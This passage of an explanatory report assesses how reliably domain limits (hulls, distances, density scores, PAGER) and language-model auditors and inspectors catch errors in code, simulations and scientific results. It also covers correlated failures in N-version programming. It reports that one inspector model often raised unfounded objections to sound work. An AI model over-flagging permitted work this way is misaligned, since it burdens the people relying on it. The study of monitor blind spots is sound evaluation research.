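A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it has the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. The hull excludes (8, 1) but includes (5, 5), which lies in the wide gap between the four small molecules and the large one. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give a clearer example in which all the training points lie on a circle and the hull includes the empty middle.

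The developer could instead measure the distance from a new molecule to its nearest neighbor in the training data. The molecule at (5, 5) is 4.2 units from its nearest neighbor, so a limit of 2 units would exclude it. The same limit would include the molecules at (3, 3) and (7, 7), which are both 1.4 units from their nearest neighbors, but only (3, 3) has several training molecules nearby. The single data point near (7, 7) might be a fluke or a bad measurement. Averaging over several neighbors would help, but then the developer has to choose how many to use, as well as how to measure distance.

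Density estimates take account of how many training points are nearby. Kernel density estimation (KDE) puts a small hill on every training point and adds up the heights. Schultz and colleagues use a hill whose height at distance D from its center is proportional to 1 − (D/h)², and zero beyond the distance h, which statisticians call the bandwidth. They then convert the density at a new point x into a dissimilarity

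d = 1 − KDE(x) / max KDE(a)

where the maximum is over all the training points a. In the most crowded part of the training data d is 0, and where no hill reaches it is 1.

With a bandwidth of 3, the point (1, 1) gets a height of 1 from its own hill, 8/9 from each of the two neighbors at distance 1, and 7/9 from (2, 2), for a total of 32/9. The other three small molecules have the same total, which is the maximum. At (3, 3), the four hills add up to 16/9, so d is 1 − 16/32, or 0.5. At (7, 7), the single hill contributes 7/9, so d is 1 − 7/32, or 0.78.

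| New molecule | Within both ranges | Inside the hull | Distance to nearest neighbor | Dissimilarity d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | Yes | Yes | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| (7, 7) | Yes | Yes | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| (5, 5) | Yes | Yes | 4.2 | 1 |
| (8, 1) | Yes | No | 6.0 | 1 |

A cutoff of 0.7 would accept only (3, 3). The value of d depends on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 5, the hills would reach further and d at (5, 5) would fall from 1 to 0.85. Schultz and colleagues rescale every feature to the same spread, so that a feature measured in large units does not dominate the distances. They then let a standard program choose the bandwidth from the data.

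### Why the hull fails with many features

The convex hull has a more serious problem when a model uses many features. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than 100 features, a new input almost never falls inside the hull of any realistic training set.

The reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also explains. Removing a layer 0.05 thick from every face of a cube with sides of length 1 leaves 81% of the area in two dimensions, but only 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003%, of the volume in 100 dimensions. Nearly every point is therefore extreme in some direction, and the training set would need an even more extreme point in that direction to enclose it.

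A 1988 theorem covers points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues randomly chose some of the 512 internal features that a trained network computes from photographs, and checked what share of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

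Even when data vary in only a few ways, the number of training points needed for new points to fall inside their convex hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial points along a curve, where a single number fixes the position of each point. If the curve bends through many dimensions, the number of training points needed still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a new point almost never falls inside the hull when there are more features than training points, which makes the hull test useless.

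There is a strong argument against using the hull of the training data as a domain limit. Image classifiers are often right about test images outside the hull, so being outside is a poor sign of unreliability, and an inspector that accepted only predictions inside it would reject nearly everything. One of the datasets that Schultz and colleagues use has 408 examples and 25 features, so a hull around it would probably exclude most new materials too.

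Distance may still be useful, because a point can be outside the hull and near the training data. Each corner of a ten-dimensional unit cube is outside the hull of the other 1,023 corners, yet has ten neighbors one unit away. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images in its image-classification work fall outside the training hull, but that the extent of the extrapolation is "significant yet limited". A distance limit can take that extent into account.

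Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. Two random corners of a cube with 1,000 dimensions differ in about 500 coordinates, with a standard deviation of about 16, so nearly all pairs are about the same distance apart. Real data have more structure, but irrelevant features similarly make distances less informative. A developer using distance or density should first reduce the features to those that matter for the prediction.

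### A test of the density method

Schultz and colleagues (*npj Computational Materials*, 2025) tested their dissimilarity measure on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset, Friedman. The materials datasets covered how easily impurity atoms move through metals (408 cases), how radiation changes the temperature at which steel turns brittle (2,049), the strength of steel alloys (312), and the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting (about 6,250). The researchers trained four kinds of model on each dataset, including a random forest and a set of neural networks.

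The researchers needed test cases that varied in how unfamiliar they were to the model. They held out random fifths of the data, and they also sorted each dataset into two or three clusters of similar cases, trained on all but one cluster, and tested on the one left out.

The researchers also needed a ground truth for which cases are outside a model's domain. Because there is no agreed definition, they used four, based on chemical knowledge, the error of a single prediction, the average error of a group, and the accuracy of the model's uncertainty estimates.

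In the chemical test, the dissimilarity measure almost perfectly separated steels from 15 other alloys based on copper, aluminum or unusual mixtures of iron. This test was easy because there were few other alloys and most were plainly different from steel. On the harder impurity data, being 95% sure that an accepted material came from a trustworthy chemical group requires a cutoff of 0.45, which accepts only 20% of the trustworthy materials.

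For single predictions, a case counted as inside the domain if the model's error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. This standard is lenient because a model can beat the mean and still be too inaccurate to use. The table shows results for the random forest. Schultz and colleagues chose each cutoff to maximize F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted predictions that met the standard) and recall (the share of predictions meeting the standard that the rule accepted).

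| Data | Predictions that met the standard | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurities in metals | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Brittleness of irradiated steel | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Steel strength | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Superconductors | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Friedman (artificial) | 73% | 93% | 86% |

The method worked very well on the impurity data, where an inspector that accepted only cases below the cutoff would cut selective risk from 43% to 4%, at a coverage of about 53%. But on the other three materials datasets, precision equals the share of all predictions that met the standard, and recall is 100%, so the rule accepted all or nearly all predictions and filtered out almost no errors. The same happened in seven of the 20 combinations of dataset and model.

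Schultz and colleagues report an F1 above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations and take this as evidence of good separation. But accepting every superconductor prediction already gives an F1 of 0.77. They do warn that a recall of 1 with low precision is a problem, and advise users to pick a stricter cutoff. That could help, because the dissimilarity measure still contains some information about the superconductors. Averaged over all cutoffs, precision was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for accepting everything.

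The results for groups look much better. Schultz and colleagues sorted the test cases by dissimilarity into ten groups and computed each group's average error. Error generally rose with dissimilarity, and in 16 of the 20 combinations a cutoff perfectly separated the groups that beat the mean from those that didn't. Part of the improvement is real, because averaging reduces the effect of luck in single predictions. But a perfect score is fairly easy to get with only ten groups and a cutoff chosen and tested on the same groups. The researchers acknowledge that this can lead to overfitting.

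The results were weakest for the models' own uncertainty estimates. F1 exceeded 0.7 in 11 of the 20 combinations, and in two combinations, the dissimilarity measure did worse than treating every group as inside the domain.

Schultz and colleagues describe four conditions under which the method can fail. If the features contain no information about the property, the model is wrong everywhere and no boundary can help. If its uncertainty estimates are bad everywhere, no cutoff can separate good ones from bad ones. If the data do not form distinct clusters, leaving one out does not produce unfamiliar test cases, so the developer cannot find the right cutoff. Finally, with too many features, the density estimate itself could fail. The researchers did not see a complete failure of this kind, but F1 on the impurity data was about 0.09 lower with large sets of features, up to 1,000, than with 25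 or 50.

The density test uses a single cutoff because materials datasets are small and a more complex inspector, such as a trained assessor, might overfit. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies the test to models of 33 materials properties, so each new prediction is labeled as inside or outside the domain. The test needs no access to the model's internal workings, but it needs the features of the training data, which the buyer of a commercial model may not have.

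### Familiar inputs with wrong predictions

Every boundary described so far depends only on the inputs. It can protect against errors only if similar inputs have similar answers, and in chemistry they sometimes don't. Replacing one hydrogen atom in acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, with a fluorine atom produces fluoroacetic acid, a deadly poison. The two molecules have nearly the same size and shape, but the body turns fluoroacetic acid into a compound that blocks the cells' energy supply. Chemists call such a large difference in effect between similar molecules an activity cliff.

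A distance limit fails here because toxicity can change sharply between similar molecules. Suppose toxicity changes at most tenfold for each unit of distance between molecules. The toxicity of a new molecule 0.3 units from a tested one then differs by a factor of at most 10^0.3, or about 2. If toxicity instead changes a thousandfold over the same 0.3 units, the tested molecule is no guide to the new one's toxicity, but a distance limit will still accept the new molecule.

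Chemical similarity also depends on the property being predicted. The OECD's 2023 framework cautions that a general similarity index may not be enough, because a fragment of a molecule can be crucial for one property and irrelevant to another. Sometimes the combination of fragments matters, as with cross-linking agents.

A model's own uncertainty estimate may not reveal a cliff either. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several versions of a model and measure how much their predictions differ. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023) shows the weakness of uncertainty estimates with a curve that follows y = x² except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it is 20 lower. If no training points fall in that range, every version may continue the smooth curve and predict about 6.25 at x = 2.5, where the true value is −13.75. The estimated uncertainty would be low because the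 versions agree, but each would be wrong by about 20. A model can also extrapolate well to inputs for which its uncertainty is high.

Thiagarajan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of input. In-distribution inputs resemble the training data. Out-of-support inputs come from the same general space, but their values or combinations of values are missing from the training data. For example, a large alcohol is out of support for a model trained on small alcohols and large acids. Out-of-distribution inputs, such as a metal alloy given to the same model, come from a different space.

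PAGER adds a second score to the uncertainty. It requires a model that makes each prediction from a reference case, called an anchor, and the difference between the anchor and the new case. For a model of boiling points, the anchor might be ethanol. PAGER predicts the new molecule's boiling point from many anchors in turn and uses the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. It then reverses the roles, using the new molecule as the anchor to predict ethanol's boiling point, which is known to be 78 °C. A prediction of 120 °C would be off by 42 degrees. The largest such error over a sample of training cases is the non-conformity score:

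score(x) = max over r of |y_r − F(x, r − x)|

Here x is the new case, r is a training case with known value y_r, and F is the model. For each score, PAGER labels the lowest quarter of values low, the highest quarter high and the rest moderate. It combines the two scores into four levels of risk.

| Uncertainty | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | In-distribution | Low risk |
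| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

One test used data on how drugs interact with their biological targets, described by 32,000 features. The researchers left the highest 30% of values out of the training data. They then measured what share of the cases in each method's two safest levels were among the worst fifth of predictions. The share was 19% for DEUP, which trains a separate model to predict errors, and 7% for PAGER. Random ratings would give about 20%.

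In another experiment, the task was to estimate how far an image had been rotated. When PAGER used either score alone, about 13% of the cases in the two safest levels were among the worst fifth. Using both scores lowered this to 10%. Thiagarajan and colleagues claim that PAGER reduced both misses and false alarms by more than 50% on their larger benchmarks, but the gains varied. On one artificial benchmark with a gap in its training data, PAGER missed slightly more bad cases than DEUP.

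PAGER's levels are also relative, so a quarter of any batch counts as high uncertainty even if the model is right about the whole batch. The levels rank predictions but do not give the error rate a reliability map needs. A buyer with black-box access can't use the method, because someone has to train the model with anchors or at least add a new final stage to it. If the training data contain no trace of a cliff, neither score can be expected to reveal it.

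More recent work on image classifiers also suggests that methods good at detecting unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily good at detecting errors. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) ranks uncertainty methods by how well they detect out-of-distribution images and by how well they track regret, the part of a model's error that the best possible model would avoid. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between the two rankings ranged from −0.30 to 0.26 across six image collections. Developers therefore have little reason to expect a method that detects out-of-distribution images well to also detect avoidable errors well.

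The OECD advises regulators to look beyond the domain boundary and check how well the model predicts similar substances with known properties, preferably ones that were not in its training data. If the model did badly on close relatives of a new molecule, being well inside the domain adds little confidence in its prediction. Good results on newly tested relatives can make a prediction more credible even when the molecule is formally outside the domain.

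Knowledge of mechanisms can expose errors that no measure of similarity would find. Some models flag chemicals that contain fragments known to be toxic. Such a model may report no danger only because its developers had no data on a fragment. Chemicals can cause skin allergies by binding to proteins, so if a model predicts that a substance known to bind to proteins is harmless, the company has to explain why the prediction should stand. The same applies if the body is known to turn the substance into something hazardous, as it does with fluoroacetic acid. According to the framework, this part of the assessment is likely to be the most complex, and to require expert judgment even when software supplies a full report.

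## Language models that audit code, simulations and scientific results

A language model can attempt some of the expert judgment that a domain limit leaves out, because it can read and critique a piece of work. It doesn't need the inspected model's training data or a record of that model's past errors. It gives the user reasons for its verdict, but both can be wrong, so developers have to test it on work whose faults they already know.

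### An auditor from another company

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, preprint, November 2026) tests a product called CrossAudit. One language model writes code, and an auditor model reads it and grades each objection as blocking or advisory. The auditor comes from a different vendor, on the premise that a model is not impartial when it reviews work by its own vendor's models. Before the auditor reads anything, ordinary programs run fixed checks, such as whether every file the code depends on exists. If a check fails, the code goes back to the model that wrote it, whatever the auditor concludes.

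In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two short Python functions for each of 540 problems from two public collections. Each problem had visible tests, which the writer and the auditor could see, and hidden tests, which neither could. Of the functions that passed the visible tests, 910 also passed the hidden ones and counted as correct, while 110 failed them and counted as defective. The bugs in these 110 functions are harder to spot than typical bugs because the visible tests had already caught the obvious ones.

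The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read all 110 defective functions and a random 150 of the correct ones, eight times each. A function counted as flagged if at least one reading produced a blocking objection. The table also shows other settings Dong tried. We calculated coverage and selective risk for all 1,020 functions that passed the visible tests.

| Auditor | Defective code flagged | Correct code flagged | Coverage | Selective risk |
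|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 1 reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 95% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 82% | 9.2% |
| The same, with an extra instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 61% | 6.9% |
| Three models, 20 readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% | 63% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 97% | 10.8% |

Eight readings lower selective risk by less than two percentage points, and about four in five of the functions they flag are correct. Adding one sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests don't cover doubled the share of defects flagged, but the auditor then rejected more than a third of the correct code.

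More readings would probably find more defects. Seventeen of the 110 defects turned up in only one of the eight readings, so each reading was the only one to find about two defects (17/8) on average. The eighth reading therefore added an average of 1.9 percentage points to the share of defects found. Dong had decided in advance to call the curve flat only if this gain fell below one point.

The product assumes that an auditor from another vendor is better, but this experiment doesn't show whether that is true. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from the same vendor as the model that wrote the code, did poorly. However, it objected to 59% of the defective functions and graded most of those objections as advisory. If advisory objections count as flags, Sonnet beats Terra's 35%, though it also flags 34% of correct code against Terra's 19%. The product also ran Sonnet at a setting that makes repeated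 readings nearly identical, so reading again added little.

A flag also doesn't mean that the auditor found the fault. Dong kept the auditor's texts and had them rated for only one reading. In that reading, the auditor objected to nine of the defective functions and described the actual failure in five to seven of them. Some false alarms may be real defects that the hidden tests miss. In a repeat run, the auditor flagged 20 functions that were counted as correct, and two of them disagreed with the reference solution on an input the auditor had named.

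### Defects that the specification does not settle

The first three auditor families (Terra, a Claude model and GPT-6 Astra) read the 110 defective functions 20 times between them and never flagged 57 of them. Two language models then judged whether the written description of each of these 57 problems determines the answer that the hidden test expects. They agreed that it does not in 44 cases (77%). They agreed in only two cases that the description determines the answer and the visible tests had never tried the relevant input.

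Suppose the description asks for the most common word in a list. When two words tie, the program returns the one that comes first alphabetically, but the hidden test expects the one that appears first in the list. The program fails the test, but an auditor who reads the description has no grounds for calling it wrong.

Dong chose this analysis after seeing the results. An earlier classification of the same 57 defects had attributed 46 to inputs that the visible tests never tried, and the conclusion reversed when the definitions, the order of the questions and the raters changed. Neither of the two raters was human. One was an AI agent built on Claude, which also designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. The other was GPT-6 Astra, one of the auditors whose misses were used to select these defects. An unrelated paper provides some outside support, as it had named 12 of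 the problems as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of these are among the defects, and the raters had labelled nine of those eleven undetermined.

Incomplete specifications also can't fully explain the missed defects, because many of the defects that the auditors flagged had incomplete specifications too. A third model, asked a slightly different question, found the description insufficient for 38 of the 57 missed defects (67%) and 23 of the 53 flagged ones (43%). That model was inconsistent, giving the same answer on only seven of 11 repeated cases. Chance also plays a part, since 20 independent readings that each have a 5% chance of catching a defect will all miss it 36% of the time. When Dong extended the test to six sets of auditors and 40 readings, the number of defects never flagged fell from 57 to 32.

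The 30% detection rate therefore depends partly on the test problems. The same auditor's rate might be higher for a company that writes precise specifications and lower for one that writes vague ones.

A misleading description can cause false alarms too. Dong also used SciCode, a collection of research problems that scientists divided into steps, each with numeric tests that the auditor did not see. When the auditor's instructions opened with the whole problem, it flagged 88% of the defective steps and 69% of the correct ones, sometimes objecting that a single step did not solve the whole problem. When new instructions told it to judge the step, it flagged 73% of the defective steps and 36% of the correct ones in the same programs. An expert review found that some of SciCode's tests reject correct solutions.

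### Results that are wrong in every file

In another of Dong's experiments, the auditor checked reported results. Each item contained a program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a one-paragraph report. Dong made a clean version and a faulty version from each of 74 correct SciCode programs. In 49 of the faulty versions, the files were inconsistent, for example because two digits were swapped in the report. In the other 25, the same wrong number, either 1,000 times too large or off by 5%, appeared in the log, the results file and the report.

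CrossAudit's fixed checks require every number in a report to cite the file and passage it came from, then compare the number with that passage. They flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and no clean ones. They could not catch any of the 25 results that were wrong in every file, because they only compare copies of a number and those copies matched.

The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25 after four readings. It usually calculated the answer from the code. In one case, it worked out that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, but the report gave 1,000. A later review of the objections found that 21 were sound and two relied on wrong arithmetic.

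Running the program again is a simpler way to catch such errors. It missed only four of the 74 faults. In each of those four, the changed number was so close to zero that the difference fell within the comparison's tolerance. When a program is easy to run, a user should run it before asking a language model to read it. The auditor is more useful when a run would take weeks or needs data that nobody will share, but its hand calculations are also least likely to work in those cases. Dong acknowledges that the test files were small.

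The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 clean items, and the raters found that eight of these objections were correct. Some reports, for instance, stated that the program had used the inputs in a certain file, when the inputs were written into the program. The auditor's false-alarm rate is 16% if we count all 12 objections and 5% if we count only the four mistaken ones. A tester who doesn't read the objections to supposedly clean work may count errors in the test as errors by the auditor.

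A similar experiment with tables of measurements found that fixed checks and the model auditor catch different faults. Dong planted one fault in each of 140 tables of 120 rows. A program written from each table's documentation flagged 92 of them, the auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The auditor also flagged four of 140 clean tables, while the program flagged none. The auditor caught some errors that require reasoning across columns. For example, one row gave the average radius of three atoms as 1.6 picometers and the difference between the largest and smallest radius as 135. Three radii that differ by that much must average at least 45, so the auditor concluded that the units were mixed. But it found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, which the program caught easily, and neither found any of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled some of the values to be predicted.

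A mistake in Dong's own project shows how a consistent error can get past fixed checks. In one study, auditors read the wrong program 384 times. The automated checks all passed because they tested only whether the program was the same in every condition, and it was. The AI agent running the study eventually noticed that a program on its screen returned the answer that the hidden tests were supposed to reject.

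### Testing an inspector with planted errors

Planting an error gives the tester a known fault to look for, but measuring false alarms also requires sound work. The preprint *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, September 2026) describes a procedure for chemistry teaching that uses both. The tester takes a laboratory report that an instructor has verified and makes a copy with exactly one fact changed. The language model evaluates each version in a separate conversation.

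Each conversation has three steps. The tester first makes a routine request to evaluate the results, which measures whether the model notices an error unprompted. The tester then mentions, without details, that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong. Finally, the tester asks for a line-by-line audit. With the verified report, the second step tests whether the model gives in to an authority who has offered no evidence.

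The demonstration was very small. It used one verified report and five altered ones, for a total of six conversations and 18 responses. All the responses came from an unidentified model behind the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026. The model found three of the five errors at the first step and the other two after the hint. The later finds are weaker evidence because the hint was true for the altered reports and would make any reader look harder.

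One mistake the model found late was a unit error that made the scale of the experiment wrong. The model had first calculated a yield by assuming that the peroxide would run out before the other ingredients. After it noticed the unit error, it kept that assumption, which was wrong at the corrected scale, so its new yield was wrong too. A tester should therefore score finding an error separately from repairing it.

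The model raised speculative doubts about the verified report but kept the correct yield. With only this one clean report, the test can't give a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate, since a model that wrongly rejects 30% of clean reports would accept a single one 70% of the time. Lavinda scored the responses alone and knew which reports had been altered. Three of the five altered versions differed from the original in more than the intended fact. Lavinda presents the results as a demonstration of the method, and they support little beyond that.

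Planted errors can also be much easier to find than natural ones. In one of Dong's code studies, the auditor flagged 90 of 92 functions with planted defects (98%) after eight readings, compared with 33 of the 110 natural defects (30%), which a language model had produced. It flagged 11 of the 92 functions before the defects were planted. The planted and natural defects came from different problems, so the comparison isn't exact, but testing with only planted defects would have overstated the auditor's ability to find natural ones.

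### A Creator and an Inspector for material models

When the laws of physics restrict the right answer, a tester can check a model's output against those laws instead of using hidden tests. Tacke, Busch and colleagues did this in a May 2026 preprint, *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, for models that predict the stress in a material when it is stretched, squeezed or sheared. A language-model agent called the Creator writes the code for a small neural network that learns from laboratory measurements. A second agent, the Inspector, reads the code and checks it against nine constraints. If it finds a violation, it sends the code back with its reasons.

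| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic consistency | Deforming the material and letting it return creates or destroys no energy |
| Symmetric stress | Internal forces produce no net twist |
| Objectivity | Turning the whole deformed sample does not change its stored energy |
| Material symmetry | Turning the sample before deforming it changes nothing, if the material is the same in those directions |
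| Polyconvexity | The energy has a mathematical shape that keeps the material stable |
| Growth | Squeezing the volume to zero or expanding it without limit takes infinite energy |
| Energy normalization | An undeformed sample stores no energy |
| Stress normalization | An undeformed sample has no stress |
| Non-negative energy | No deformation gives the sample less than zero energy |

The growth condition could not fail, because the experiments treated all the materials as having a fixed volume. For the other conditions, ground truth came from numerical validators, which test each model on many deformations. To test for energy conservation, for example, a validator takes the model through a closed loop of deformations and checks that the total work is zero. A violation is conclusive, but a pass means only that none of the sampled deformations revealed one. For polyconvexity, the validator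 tests a weaker stability condition.

Tacke and colleagues used four datasets, covering human brain tissue, pig skin and two kinds of rubber, one of them imaginary. They ran every configuration ten times on each dataset and collected three models per run, for a total of 120 models per configuration. Both agents ran on the same language model, either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The table shows the share of accepted models that passed all the validators.

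| Language model | Creator alone | With the Inspector | With the Inspector and optional validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

Tacke and colleagues credit the Inspector with the gains in the middle column, but for Opus it made too few correct flags to explain the gain. Of the models it flagged without the validators' help, 97% satisfied every constraint. It caused about one extra round of training per run, which suggests about 40 flags in 40 runs, of which only about one was correct. Yet the number of accepted models with a violation fell from about 12 to about 6. Even if that one correct flag led to repairs in all three models in its run, it would explain only half of the drop. The difference between 90% and 95% may be largely chance, since it amounts to about six models.

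Opus often objected to sound models, especially over their stability. Tacke and colleagues consider it desirable for an inspector to err on the side of caution. The unfounded objections did little harm, because the Creator could answer one in minutes and the Inspector added only about 25 cents to the cost of a run. Kimi raised fewer unfounded objections. Without the validators, 63% of the models it flagged violated a constraint, but it missed many other models that also violated one.

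The clearest improvement came from giving Kimi access to the validators, which raised its share of sound models from 60% to 83%. The Inspector was supposed to run them only when unsure, but Kimi usually ran all or none. When it ran them all, it had the same evidence that the researchers used as ground truth. Opus normally ran one or two, and sometimes missed a violation because it was confident and did not check. In practice, it would be better to run every validator on every model, which by the study's own standard would let no violations through. Tacke and colleagues made the validators optional to measure what the language models could judge on their own.

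A model can satisfy the constraints and still be inaccurate. The best Opus-written model for brain tissue passed all the validators and predicted shear with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For stretching, its R² was only 0.45. A model designed by human experts reached 0.96, using a different mathematical description of the deformation. An Inspector can therefore rule out some bad models, but a user still needs measurements to learn where the remaining ones predict well.

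### Checks before and after a simulation

In a March preprint, *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, Yang (2026) applies a larger set of mathematical checks to simulation code. A planning agent turns a plain-language request into a six-part specification: the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting state, the quantities to calculate and the acceptable error. Another agent writes and runs the simulation. The Judge checks the plan before the run and the results after it.

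Before the run, the Judge checks whether the units are consistent, the boundary and starting conditions fit together, the problem has a single stable solution that the chosen method will approach, the planning agent has classified the problem correctly, and the computer can handle the work. For example, many methods require that a wave cross no more than one grid cell per time step. If the wave moves at 10 meters per second and the cells are one meter wide, the Judge can reject any step longer than 0.1 seconds without running the simulation.

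After the run, the Judge looks for physically impossible results, such as a negative concentration or mass that has disappeared. Across 134 test cases, Yang counted silent failures, which are wrong answers that reach the user without a warning.

| Checks in use | Silent failures | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 42% |
| Before the run | 8 | 6% |
| Before and after the run | 2 | 1.5% |

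Most of the effect came from the checks before the run. Yang used 12 of the 134 cases to design the Judge and wrote 50 specifically to provoke failures, so 1.5% isn't the failure rate a user should expect.

The other 72 cases are better evidence, because 12 outside scientists submitted them from their own research and an independent coordinator collected them before the first run. The Judge raised the number of successful tasks from 38 to 64, with larger gains on harder problems. Successes rose from 14 to 18 of 18 textbook problems, from 17 to 27 of 30 standard ones, and from 7 to 19 of 24 at research level. These results also show roughly where the system is reliable. A scientist can expect it to handle a textbook problem but should be much more careful with a research problem.

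Yang reports a false-positive rate of 1.4% for the audit after the run, or one persistent false alarm in 72 tasks. That figure is too low. The audit flagged six results that the preprint counts as correct, and five of these flags were resolved only after somebody consulted an expert. If all six results were correct, the audit raised false alarms on 6 of 64 correct results, or 9%. The Judge also rejected two tasks before the run because of ambiguous wording that the scientists could have fixed.

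Some of the preprint's other figures conflict. The text gives the number of failures the audit missed as two, but the list of test cases shows three. According to one passage, the Judge caught all four faulty specifications, but according to another it caught 75%. Yang, the sole author, founded the company developing the system, a conflict of interest that the preprint discloses. Three outside researchers repeated the 12 development problems successfully, but the Judge was designed to pass those cases.

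### When there is nothing to check against

Both silent failures that Yang counts at the end involve problems with more than one mathematical solution. If you press on both ends of a ruler, it eventually buckles to the left or right. The equations also allow it to stay perfectly straight, although a real ruler almost never does. A simulation that returns the straight ruler satisfies the equations and conserves energy, so the Judge accepts it.

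Yang proposes changing the load by 5%, solving the problem again and flagging the result if the answer changes by more than half. Nobody had tested this when the preprint appeared. This check might identify places where the simulation is unreliable, but it wouldn't show which solution is right. The specification would need to include more information to settle that, such as a slight bend in the ruler.

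Ordinary requests also leave out information. One of Yang's test requests was "Solve the wave equation", with no region, boundary or starting state. The Judge sent the plan back, the planning agent filled the gaps, and the result counted as correct. But many other answers would have fitted the request, and the user may have wanted one of those. Yang's guarantee on the size of the error applies only if the specification describes the problem the user meant.

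Dong tested how well a language model fills such gaps in code. The test used 32 of the defects that the first auditors had missed and the raters had called undetermined. For each one, a model saw the inputs on which the program failed, but not the expected answers, and added one rule to the description. In 23 cases, the new rule contradicted the hidden tests. An auditor that read the expanded descriptions identified the fault in the other nine programs, but in none of these 23. It identified no faults with the original descriptions or with a harmless addition of the same length. The nine successes came from only five problems, so the improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

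A model's guess is therefore a poor substitute for asking the person who wants the program. In the example of the most common word, the auditor could ask that person what should happen when two words tie. The answer would give the writer a rule to follow and the tester a new test. Until someone answers, an input with a tie has no ground truth, and a reliability map should mark it as undecided instead of giving it a low probability of being right.

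## When the inspector makes the same mistakes

CrossAudit uses an auditor from a different vendor in the hope that it will not share the code writer's blind spots. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, applies the same idea to ordinary software. Several teams write the same program without talking to one another, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

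### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment that tested whether such failures are independent. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

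All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities. They could consult any book but not one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers used different tests for each program because a common set might have removed the shared faults they were looking for.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or got any of 241 outputs wrong.

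Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight failed. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the expected number of tests with shared failures would be 127 if the programs failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

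One pair of programs shows what this means for an inspector. A Virginia program failed 323 times and an Irvine program failed 97 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.03. They shared 94. Anyone who used the Virginia program to check the Irvine one would have had an inspector that was right 99.97% of the time overall and wrong on nearly every case that mattered. (The two programs may have given different wrong outputs on some of those 94 tests, and a comparison would then still have revealed a problem.)

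Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students checked for only one of these. The researchers thought none of the shared faults came from the specification. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes on the same parts.

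The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

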